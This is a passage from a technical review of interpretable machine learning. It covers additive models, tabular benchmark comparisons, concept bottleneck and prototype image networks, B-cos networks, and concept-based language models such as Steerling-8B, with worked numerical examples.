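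A doctor can repair such a model by deleting the asthma graph or drawing a new one. Caruana and colleagues demonstrated this on old records but did not try the repaired model on patients. The repair also requires knowledge that the data do not contain. Deleting the graph treats asthma as harmless, but Caruana and colleagues state that the real risk without hospital care is much higher. A doctor cannot tell from the records how much higher, because most of these patients received intensive care. Test accuracy cannot guide the repair either, because the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients. A correct model would probably score slightly worse on them than the dangerous one.

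### Comparisons with other models on many tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data. High accuracy therefore doesn't always require a black box, though an additive model may not match the best black box on a given table.

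*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compares 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, using more than 700,000 training runs. Of these datasets, 137 have a number to predict (regression) and 79 have a yes-or-no outcome (classification). In regression, EBMs had the best average rank, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and IGANN, an additive model made of neural networks. These three stayed ahead when the test cases had outcomes from a range that was missing in training. In classification, EBMs were only slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were too close to separate.

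EBMs ranked above additive networks, although an earlier study by IGANN's own developers had found the reverse. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow EBMs to use pair terms. IGANN was also the slowest method to train in their comparison. Because they tested no black boxes, a developer can use their results to decide which readable model to try first, but not to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a readable model.

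### The gap to tabular foundation models

The black boxes have improved a great deal since Kruschel and colleagues posted their study in September 2024. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables, to predict a missing column from examples. A user gives the model a whole table with known outcomes and the new cases, and it predicts outcomes for the new cases without further training. TabPFN-3.5, one of the leading models, has 220 million parameters. To follow one prediction, a reader would have to trace how these parameters combine the new case with every row of the user's table.

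TabArena, a public leaderboard, allows a direct comparison with EBMs. It uses 51 datasets, which its makers selected from 1,053 to represent real tabular problems, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Methods receive Elo ratings based on how often they beat one another. A random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

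*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings below, which are from the end of October 2026. "Avoidable error" is the average share of a method's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. The last four rows are for tuned models that combine several versions.

| Method | Rating, all 51 datasets | Avoidable error | Rating, 13 regression datasets |
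|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 2,144 |
| RealMLP (ordinary neural network) | 1,476 | 15.1% | 1,670 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 17.1% | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 1,183 |

The EBM ranks 58th of 99 entries, many of which are variants of the same method. Its rating is 703 points below the leader's, which corresponds to losing about 98% of direct comparisons. It would lose about 71% of comparisons against LightGBM. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination of several, is rated 1,220. Cheng and colleagues develop a competing foundation model but have no obvious stake in the EBM's position, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives very similar ratings for the methods that both reports list.

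The gap is largest in regression, where the EBM is far behind the foundation models and slightly behind the random forest. Regression is also where Billa and colleagues found EBMs strongest among readable methods. A model can therefore be the best readable one and still be far behind the best model of any kind. But the margins of error are wide because there are only 13 regression datasets.

This gap has opened since June 2025, when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard with RealMLP first and boosted trees close behind. Foundation models now hold all of the top ten places, although ratings from the two dates are not comparable because they shift as new methods join. Ordinary networks and boosted trees now share most of the EBM's distance from the top.

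Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method can lose almost every comparison by a margin no user would notice. Avoidable error measures the size of the difference but can exaggerate it on easy problems. For example, raising AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error. Prior Labs points to two such datasets in TabArena, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish company bankruptcies. Averaging over 51 datasets also hides the noisy ones on which many models do equally well, as the Rashomon argument predicts.

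Foundation models also have less of an advantage in some practical conditions. On another benchmark, BeyondArena, Prior Labs found that tuned ordinary networks did best on very large tables, on cases from a later period than the training data, and on cases from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. Table size partly explains the last two results, because TabPFN-3.5 matched the tuned networks there when the researchers excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows.

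### Two extensions

Some designs try to keep the readable form while allowing more complicated relationships. NIMO, from the 2026 ICLR conference, starts from a weighted sum and lets a neural network adjust each weight according to the other features:

F(x) = b0 + sum of bi × xi × (1 + gi(all the other features))

The design makes every g zero when the other features have their average values, so the weight bi is the exact effect of feature i for a case that is otherwise average. If the weight for age is 0.5 and the network returns 0.4 for a particular patient, the weight for that patient is 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.7. These adjustments can represent interactions among any number of features. However, they come from an ordinary network, so a reader can see how large an adjustment is but not why the network made it.

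Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, stack additive models in layers. Every connection between two units carries its own learned curve, and each unit adds up the curves that arrive. A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model. With two layers it can already multiply two features, because

x1 × x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4

and each step on the right is a sum or a curve. The units in the middle no longer correspond to columns of the table, however, so a reader can see every curve but may not know what quantity goes into it.

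The curves also become harder to describe as they become more flexible. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained a small language model with KAN layers on 60,000 short exchanges with a fictional fish. The layers contained 884,736 curves. The researchers checked whether a simple formula, such as a cubic, fitted each of the 50 most active curves in each layer almost perfectly. With the least flexible curves, which combine only six fixed shapes, 97% passed. The share fell to 18.7% with more flexible curves and to 13.3% with curves that were more flexible still.

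The extra flexibility did not improve the model's predictions, and even the simplest KAN was slightly less accurate than a version with ordinary layers. These results come from a language model and may not carry over to tabular data. But they show that a curve on every connection is not enough to make a network readable, because even a curve that fits a cubic has no obvious meaning among hundreds of thousands of others.

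### Where additive models fail

**Correlated features.** When features always move together, the data do not determine how to divide a score between them, as with the two lenders' formulas for income and savings. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. One high-risk patient received 0.31 points for hospital stays ever, 0.30 for stays in the past 12 months, 0.28 for the past six months and 0.21 for the past three. A stay in the past three months counts towards all four, so the total of 1.1 is much more certain than the division. Correlation also complicates repairs. If a developer removes the asthma column and retrains, the graph for chronic lung disease may pick up part of the false pattern, to the extent that the same patients have both conditions. Training with the column and deleting the asthma graph afterwards is safer.

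**Interactions among many features.** An additive network limited to single features and pairs can miss a pattern that depends on three features together. Suppose an alarm should sound when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is independently on half the time. Knowing the position of any one or two switches leaves the probability of an alarm at 50%, so every curve and heat map is flat and the model can only guess. A decision tree with eight end points gets every case right. Adding terms for three features would solve this problem, but 46 features form 15,180 triples, and a two-dimensional picture cannot show a triple the way it shows a pair.

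The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they contribute for one patient, and estimate that often fewer than 100 matter. Sorting explains single decisions well but is less useful for finding errors like the asthma rule, because a doctor may never look at the graph that contains the error.

Agarwal and colleagues note that an additive model is readable only if its features are readable too. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 curves, one for each colour value of each pixel. Moving a bird slightly to the left would change the input to many curves, although the correct answer would stay the same. In text, a model that scores each word separately has to give "good" the same score in "good" and "not good". Terms for pairs of words can handle that phrase, but not a sentence whose meaning depends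 on ten words and their order.

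## Can image and signal networks decide through concepts and examples people recognise?

A readable model can't classify a photograph until features larger than pixels, such as a wing or a beak, have been detected. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks use ordinary, unreadable layers to detect these features and make only the final steps readable. B-cos networks change the arithmetic in every layer, so that the computation for any one image reduces to a single weighted sum.

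### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a prediction has to pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit for each concept. The layers up to that point, g, turn the image into concepts, and the rest, f, turns the concepts into a label:

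concepts = g(image)

label = f(concepts)

The design was tested on two tasks. The first was to identify bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The training images need concept labels as well as the right answer, but new images need neither.

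Training involves two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the label loss does the same for the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and the two parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's typical mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

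label loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the labels, and with λ at 0 the model is an ordinary black box.

Suppose that such a network has to tell an indigo bunting from a blue grosbeak, which is also blue but has brown bars on its wings. It scores each concept from 0 to 1 and then adds up:

indigo bunting = 3 × blue body − 2 × brown wing bars

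blue grosbeak = 2 × blue body + 2 × brown wing bars

For one photograph, g returns 0.9 for the blue body and 0.1 for the wing bars. The totals are 2.5 for indigo bunting and 2.0 for blue grosbeak, so the label is "indigo bunting". A birdwatcher who can see the bars, even without knowing the species, can change the wing-bar value from 0.1 to 1. The totals then become 0.7 and 3.8, and the label changes to "blue grosbeak".

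### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by copying the true concept values from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts.

Both results are probably optimistic. No real user took part, and the simulated one never made a mistake. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the true values reveal much of the answer. The bird concepts reveal even more, because Koh and colleagues dealt with noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. Each corrected value therefore describes the species and may not match the bird in the photograph.

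The training method also affects how well corrections work. Independent training gave the lowest x-ray error once all ten concepts were correct, presumably because f had learned from true values. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its concept units no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to use what they represented instead.

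### Accuracy beside the black box

In 2020 the jointly trained bottleneck model was about as accurate as a standard network. It misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for the standard network, while independent and sequential training gave errors of about 24%. On the x-rays the joint model had a slightly lower error than the standard one (0.418 against 0.441). When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the joint model misclassified 48.2% of the birds and the standard network 62.7%.

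Few datasets come with concept labels, so later methods used language models to list concepts for each class. These lists may leave out what the task depends on, or include things no image can show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for pictures of skin lesions. Their method takes the concepts from a trained black-box model instead.

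First, a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites the black box's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero) extracts candidate concepts. GPT-4.1, a commercial language model that accepts images, then proposes a name for each candidate based on pictures that strongly activate it. Because the name is only a guess, the researchers have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. They train a new concept layer on those labels and use it as the bottleneck instead of the autoencoder's units. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

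They also keep the explanations short. For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the size of their contribution and count how many it takes to cover 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the count is four, because the first four add up to 9.6 out of 10. They penalise the final layer's weights during training until the average count is five. Because five is an average, some predictions use more concepts, although the MIT News article *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes it as a limit for each prediction.

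A short explanation like this can make an error easy to find. In one case, the model labelled a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma mainly because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the label.

With about five concepts per decision, the method beat three other concept bottleneck models on the bird and skin-lesion datasets. On ImageNet it beat two of them, and the third was not run because it would have taken too much computing. The method scored three to seven percentage points below the black box on all three datasets.

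Two other studies from 2026 report smaller gaps. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained bottlenecks on top of various image encoders, which are large pretrained networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They compared these bottlenecks with a black box that is a weighted sum of the same features. The table shows their results beside the others.

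| Study and dataset | Concept bottleneck | Black box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Koh and colleagues, CUB birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| De Santis and colleagues, CUB birds | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| De Santis and colleagues, skin lesions | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| De Santis and colleagues, ImageNet | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Tapli and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes, older encoder | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Tapli and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes, best encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |
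| Tapli and colleagues, Places365 scenes, older encoder | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Figures are comparable only within a row because the underlying networks differ. The gap nearly disappears with the best encoder but is 12 points on photographs of scenes. Part of that 12-point gap comes from the vision-language model that supplied the concept scores. The same model also gave a weaker result on the ImageNet classes (about 85.5%).

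*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to black-box performance. The method builds a bottleneck by adding concepts one at a time from a large pool of unnamed concepts, choosing each to account for cases where the bottleneck still disagrees with a black-box "teacher" trained on the same features. Across six image datasets, it scored 0.4 points below the teacher on average, using about 145 concepts per dataset. The model can stop early on easy images. It reached 90% confidence about a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% confidence about a polar bear. Because the method selects concepts that increase agreement with the teacher, the bottleneck also copies any shortcut the teacher has learned. Stammer and colleagues expect people to find such shortcuts more easily in a short list of concepts, but did not test this.

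### Leakage

A small accuracy gap is good news only if the accuracy comes from the concepts. Leakage is information in a concept's score beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose two species both have blue wings, so a model given only whether the wings are blue would be right half the time. Joint training may teach the concept predictor g to return 0.91 for the bunting and 0.97 for the grosbeak, and the label predictor f to answer "grosbeak" above 0.94. The model is now always right, but a reader sees a high score for blue wings in both cases and learns nothing about how the model tells the birds apart. If the reader confirms that a bunting's wings are blue by raising 0.91 to 1, the label changes to "grosbeak".

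Leakage can be so complete that the concepts don't matter at all. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and a common type of bottleneck still classified more than 85% of images from 100 ImageNet classes correctly. This happens when g and f are both plain weighted sums. Suppose the encoder supplies two features, a and b, and the best score for some class is 3a + b. Take two meaningless concepts, p = a + b and q = a − b. The final layer can choose the weights 2 and 1:

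2p + q = 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b

The bottleneck has reproduced the black box exactly. With enough concepts, almost any set of them allows this.

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU layer inside g, which prevents the two sums from merging into one. When random strings replace sensible concepts, accuracy on the ImageNet classes then falls by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so much of the leakage remains. The change also reduces accuracy with sensible concepts, to 82.3% on the older encoder. Training the model to imitate the black box's outputs brings this back up to 85.5%, but they acknowledge that the imitation may introduce leakage of its own.

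### An audit of the bird benchmark

The most detailed evidence on leakage comes from Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They first tested classifiers that received only the original concept labels for each photograph, not the image. These classifiers identified the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time, while published concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because one person labelled each photograph, so the labels contain errors, and a network may pick up shades of a concept that a yes or no leaves out. But the difference is too large to credit to the concepts without further evidence.

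Much of the difference comes from Koh and colleagues' labels, which later work on CUB adopted. These labels assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species, so a crow photographed from the front is still labelled as having a black tail. For about one in five pairs of photograph and concept, the label disagrees with what the annotator recorded for that photograph. A network can predict these labels most easily by identifying the species and outputting that species' list of concepts.

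To see where the information entered, Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to evidence from a 33-by-33-pixel patch. A simple classifier's accuracy in predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Joint training on the species label raised it to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

Even the patch-based scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. When the model was trained on species-wide labels, its evidence lay near the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but near the body only 18% of the time for body concepts. The head is the best guide to the species, so the model also used it to predict the colour of the wings and tail. With labels made for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

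This is a serious problem for corrections. When someone looks at the tail and corrects the tail score, they change a number that f has learned to treat as evidence about the species, and much of that evidence comes from the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so it is unknown how often they go wrong for this reason.

### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which makes it a hard concept. In the blue-wing example, 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a bottleneck trained with labels for each photograph, the species accuracy attainable from those scores fell from 57% to 52%. With species-wide labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the rounded concepts can still act together as a code for the species. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256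 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own, and these models have 112 concepts.

Rounding also cannot supply a concept missing from the list. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that accuracy may fall below the black box's when the task depends strongly on unknown concepts. A residual channel, an unlabelled path from the image to the label, can carry what the named concepts miss, but corrections may then stop working. Suppose a residual channel adds 3.5 to the indigo bunting's total in the earlier example. After the birdwatcher corrects the wing bars, the totals are 4.2 for the bunting and 3.8 for the grosbeak, so the label stays wrong. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that the channel might contain its own version of the concept a person is trying to change.

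Concept embedding models have a less visible channel of this kind. They attach a list of unlabelled numbers to each concept and predict the class from those lists, but the user sees only one score per concept. In the audit, such a model identified 67.5% of the birds when trained on labels for each photograph, while a classifier that used only the visible scores identified 52.2%. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a model trained on species-wide labels by blurring the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to show a user why the prediction had changed.

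Gao and colleagues describe designs that try to keep the channel from duplicating the concepts by training against an opponent network to remove concept information from it. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. They agree that extra accuracy need not be a defect, but want developers to identify its source before crediting it to the concepts.

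De Santis and colleagues limit the number of concepts per decision, which leaves less room for hidden signals. They tested this on bird images by training the same bottleneck with random words as concepts. Real concepts did better with three to five per decision, but random words did about as well with ten or more. Even with five random words, the model was far more accurate than chance. The tight limit lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on the birds, 1.5 on ImageNet and 2.8 on skin lesions, compared with the average across limits from five to 30 concepts.

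Limiting the number of concepts per decision also fails if the concept labels give away the class. One earlier method looked for each concept only in images of the classes it was meant to describe. A concept that is positive only for crows is little more than another name for "crow". Even with random words as concepts, the method needed only one or two per decision to nearly match the black box.

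### Comparing parts of an image with stored examples

Prototype networks suit features that are easier to recognise than to name. They explain an answer by pointing to a part of the image and to a similar part of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. To learn to identify birds, it needs only species labels, not concept labels. Researchers have also built prototype networks for signals, including one for EEG recordings of brain activity that they tested with clinicians.

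ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 for CUB. If d² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a very small number, the similarity is

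   log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 3.9, and 0.3 gives 1.5. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid. It then scores each species with a weighted sum of these similarities.

In an example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. With these weights and only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

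Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It adds two terms to the usual loss, one that draws some part of each image towards a prototype of its own species and one that pushes the image's parts away from the prototypes of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that the prototype corresponds to part of a real picture. Finally, the algorithm adjusts only the weights of the sum.

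Chen and colleagues report that, on the birds and on photographs of cars, their prototype networks achieve accuracy comparable to the same networks without prototypes. By combining several prototype networks, they matched some of the best deep models of the time. They built on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, designs from the mid-2010s, and image encoders have improved since then. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues report that a plain classifier scores 91.3% with a ResNet and 96.6% with the best new encoder, so matching a ResNet no longer means matching the best black box.

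### Does the network's similarity match the human eye?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on whether the network's measure of similarity matches the judgement of a person comparing the input image with the prototype.

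The training doesn't guarantee this. The network learns to place image parts close together when that helps identify the species, and it can use any visual property that helps. Suppose that each cell has only two numbers, one for colour and one for the sharpness of the photograph, and that a prototype of a bird's head is (0.8, 0.6). The same head in a blurred photograph might be (0.8, 0.1), which gives a similarity of 1.6. A sharp picture of a twig of nearly the same colour might be (0.7, 0.6), with a similarity of 4.6. The network would then rate the twig as more similar to the prototype than the blurred head, although a person would match the two heads.

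The mistake in this example is obvious once someone sees the pictures. It is harder to notice when the two heads do look alike but the network matches them on a property the viewer hasn't thought of. The viewer then assumes a plausible reason, such as the striped crown. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a separate method, applied after training, that is meant to supply the missing reason. Its explanations are therefore post hoc and can themselves be unfaithful.

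The highlighted region may be misleading too. Saralajew and colleagues note that a cell in the last layers of a standard network can draw on most or all of the image. Citing a 2021 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, they add that positions in the grid need not match positions in the photograph. A box around the head shows where the matching cell is, but some of that cell's evidence may come from the tail or the background. Restricting every cell to a small patch solves the problem of location, but in the bird audit it reduced the accuracy of the concepts from 96% to 90%, and smaller patches reduced it further. The restriction also doesn't show what the network responds to within the patch.

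### One weighted sum for each image

B-cos networks need neither concepts nor stored examples. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, start from the sum that every ordinary unit computes. If w is the unit's list of weights and x its input, both treated as arrows, then

ordinary unit = length of w × length of x × cos(angle between w and x)

A large output can come from large weights as well as from a good match. The B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B:

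B-cos unit = length of x × |cos|^B × sign of cos

When the weights point in the same direction as the input x, the cosine is 1 and the output equals the length of x. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so an input of length 5 gives 2.5 when B is 1 but only 1.25 when B is 2. To produce large outputs for the correct class, training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

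The formula also has a convenient property. The ordinary weighted sum w·x already contains one cosine, so the unit's output equals

|cos|^(B−1) × (w·x)

For a given input, the first factor is a number. Multiplying the weights by it gives new weights, so the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum for that input. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so all the layers can be combined into one.

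A network with two inputs shows this exactly. Let B be 2 and the input be (3, 4), which has length 5. The first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so they return 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The output unit has weights (0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with (1.8, 3.2) is 0.991. It returns 0.991 × (0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2) = 3.61. Multiplying the factors along each path gives the collapsed weights:

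first input: 0.991 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.357

second input: 0.991 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.635

The inputs contribute 3 × 0.357 = 1.07 and 4 × 0.635 = 2.54, which add up to the output of 3.61. For a photograph, the same multiplication gives each pixel's contribution, and these contributions add up to the score.

Böhle and colleagues point out that ordinary ReLU networks also reduce to one weighted sum per image. The weights in that sum usually look like noise to a person, whereas those of a B-cos network tend to resemble the object. To keep the sum exact and the weights aligned with the image, developers of B-cos networks remove the ReLUs and other standard layers that would add constants or weaken the pressure to align. They also give the network each colour with its opposite, so that dark areas can contribute as much as bright ones.

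The 2022 paper reports that B-cos versions of four standard networks performed similarly to the originals on ImageNet. A follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extended the method to transformers and concluded that strong performance and interpretability need not conflict. Neither comparison includes the encoders of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how B-cos networks would perform against the strongest of them.

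The collapsed sum is exact only for the image it was computed from, because the cosines depend on the input. In the small network, subtracting the first input's contribution lowers the output from 3.61 to 2.54, but actually removing that input lowers it to 2.56, because the cosines change as well. The error is tiny here but can grow when many layers change together, so an exact account of one output may predict the effect of a change imperfectly. The contributions in the sum also aren't labelled with concepts. A radiologist might learn that one bright area supplied most of the score for "tumour" and still not know whether the network had responded to the tissue or to a marker a technician left on the film.

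## Can a language model route its output through named concepts without losing ability?

The bird classifiers chose among only 200 species. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and its text can be about anything, so it needs far more concepts. Hardly any text comes with concept labels.

### Earlier attempts

CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck language model by Sun and colleagues (2025), uses the same design as the image models, with a residual channel beside the named concepts. ChatGPT supplied the concepts for particular datasets, such as "sport" and "business" for news stories. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* considers such lists good but far too narrow for a general language model.

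Codebook features, by Tamkin and colleagues (2024), need no labels. Training replaces each hidden state (the model's list of numbers for a token) with the sum of a few entries from a learned codebook. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (0.9, 1.1) might become (1, 1). A reader can list the entries in use but still has to work out what each one means. According to Gao and colleagues, the published results cover only fairly small models and a few tasks.

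Backpack language models, by Hewitt and colleagues (2023), give every word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. If one sense of "bank" adds 2 to the score of "loan" at a weight of 1, it adds 1.4 at a weight of 0.7 and 0.2 at a weight of 0.1. Each sense raises the scores of the same words in every context, which makes its effect easy to study, but the senses have no names and a reader can't see why the model assigns the weights it does.

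### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, is much larger, with about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs announced the release of its weights in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which diagrams the model, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Guide Labs first had to create the concepts and label the training text with them. Its pipeline, Atlas, has three stages.

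1. Software cuts 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1, an openly available language model, gives each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for topic, tone and purpose, which produces about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Mistral rates how coherent each cluster is, and Guide Labs discards about 17,000. Mistral then names the rest, and merging near-duplicates leaves over 33,000 concepts.
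3. A smaller model, trained on these results, labels all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The labels are only roughly accurate. Mistral rated the smaller model's labels on new text from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94.

### Why the contributions add up exactly

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the position it is most confident about and continuing in order of confidence.

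The transformer produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each position. Normally these numbers go straight to the output layer. In Steerling-8B they first pass through a concept module, which splits them into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are the 33,732 named ones. The model also learns 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names. The residual is what is left after subtracting both. Each concept has its own embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

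The output layer scores each token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's list of weights and adding up the results. Because this step is linear, if the hidden state is a sum of parts, the token's score is the sum of the scores from each part.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, (2.5, 1.5), and that the text so far is "The company claimed a". "Tax law" has an activation of 0.9 and an embedding of (2, 0), so it supplies (1.8, 0). "Formal tone" supplies (0.4, 0.4) and an unknown concept (0, 1), which leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.1). If the output weights are (2, 1) for "deduction" and (1, 2) for "discount", the scores are:

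| Part | "deduction" | "discount" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tax law | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Formal tone | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unknown concept | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the whole hidden state by the weights gives the same totals. Deleting "tax law" lowers them to 2.9 and 3.7, so "discount" becomes the more likely word. The deletion works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating it afterwards would restore exactly what the user removed.

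An exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the residual always makes up the difference and the module passes on the same hidden state it received. If "tax law" had a random embedding, the residual would change to compensate and the first column would still add up to 6.5.

The concepts get their meaning from training, which adds three losses to the usual one. The concept loss compares activations with the Atlas labels. These labels apply to a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk. If three masked tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and an independence loss discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random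 so the model learns to rely on it less.

Leakage is a risk here, as in image models. To limit it, the module sometimes replaces its predicted concepts with the true labels during training. When Guide Labs phased out this substitution early in a smaller model, the match between the concepts and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Guide Labs therefore substituted the true labels half the time during the second half of the main training run, and phased this out only in "mid-training", a stage of 150 billion more tokens after the main run.

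### Five conditions for an interpretable model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability for a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions. The training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness.** The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention in advance, within some tolerance ξ:

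   |actual change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

3. **Validity.** The interventions are of a kind that training prepared the model for.
4. **Interpretation.** The descriptions people read are accurate about what the variables encode.
5. **Coverage.** The variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

In the example, deleting "tax law" should lower the score of "deduction" by 3.6 according to the table, and it does. The linear output layer therefore guarantees nativeness and agreement for edits made inside the module. Masking helps with validity when the question is which words of the prompt mattered. The model was trained to treat a mask as missing information, so replacing a word with a mask is a fair test of what happens without that word.

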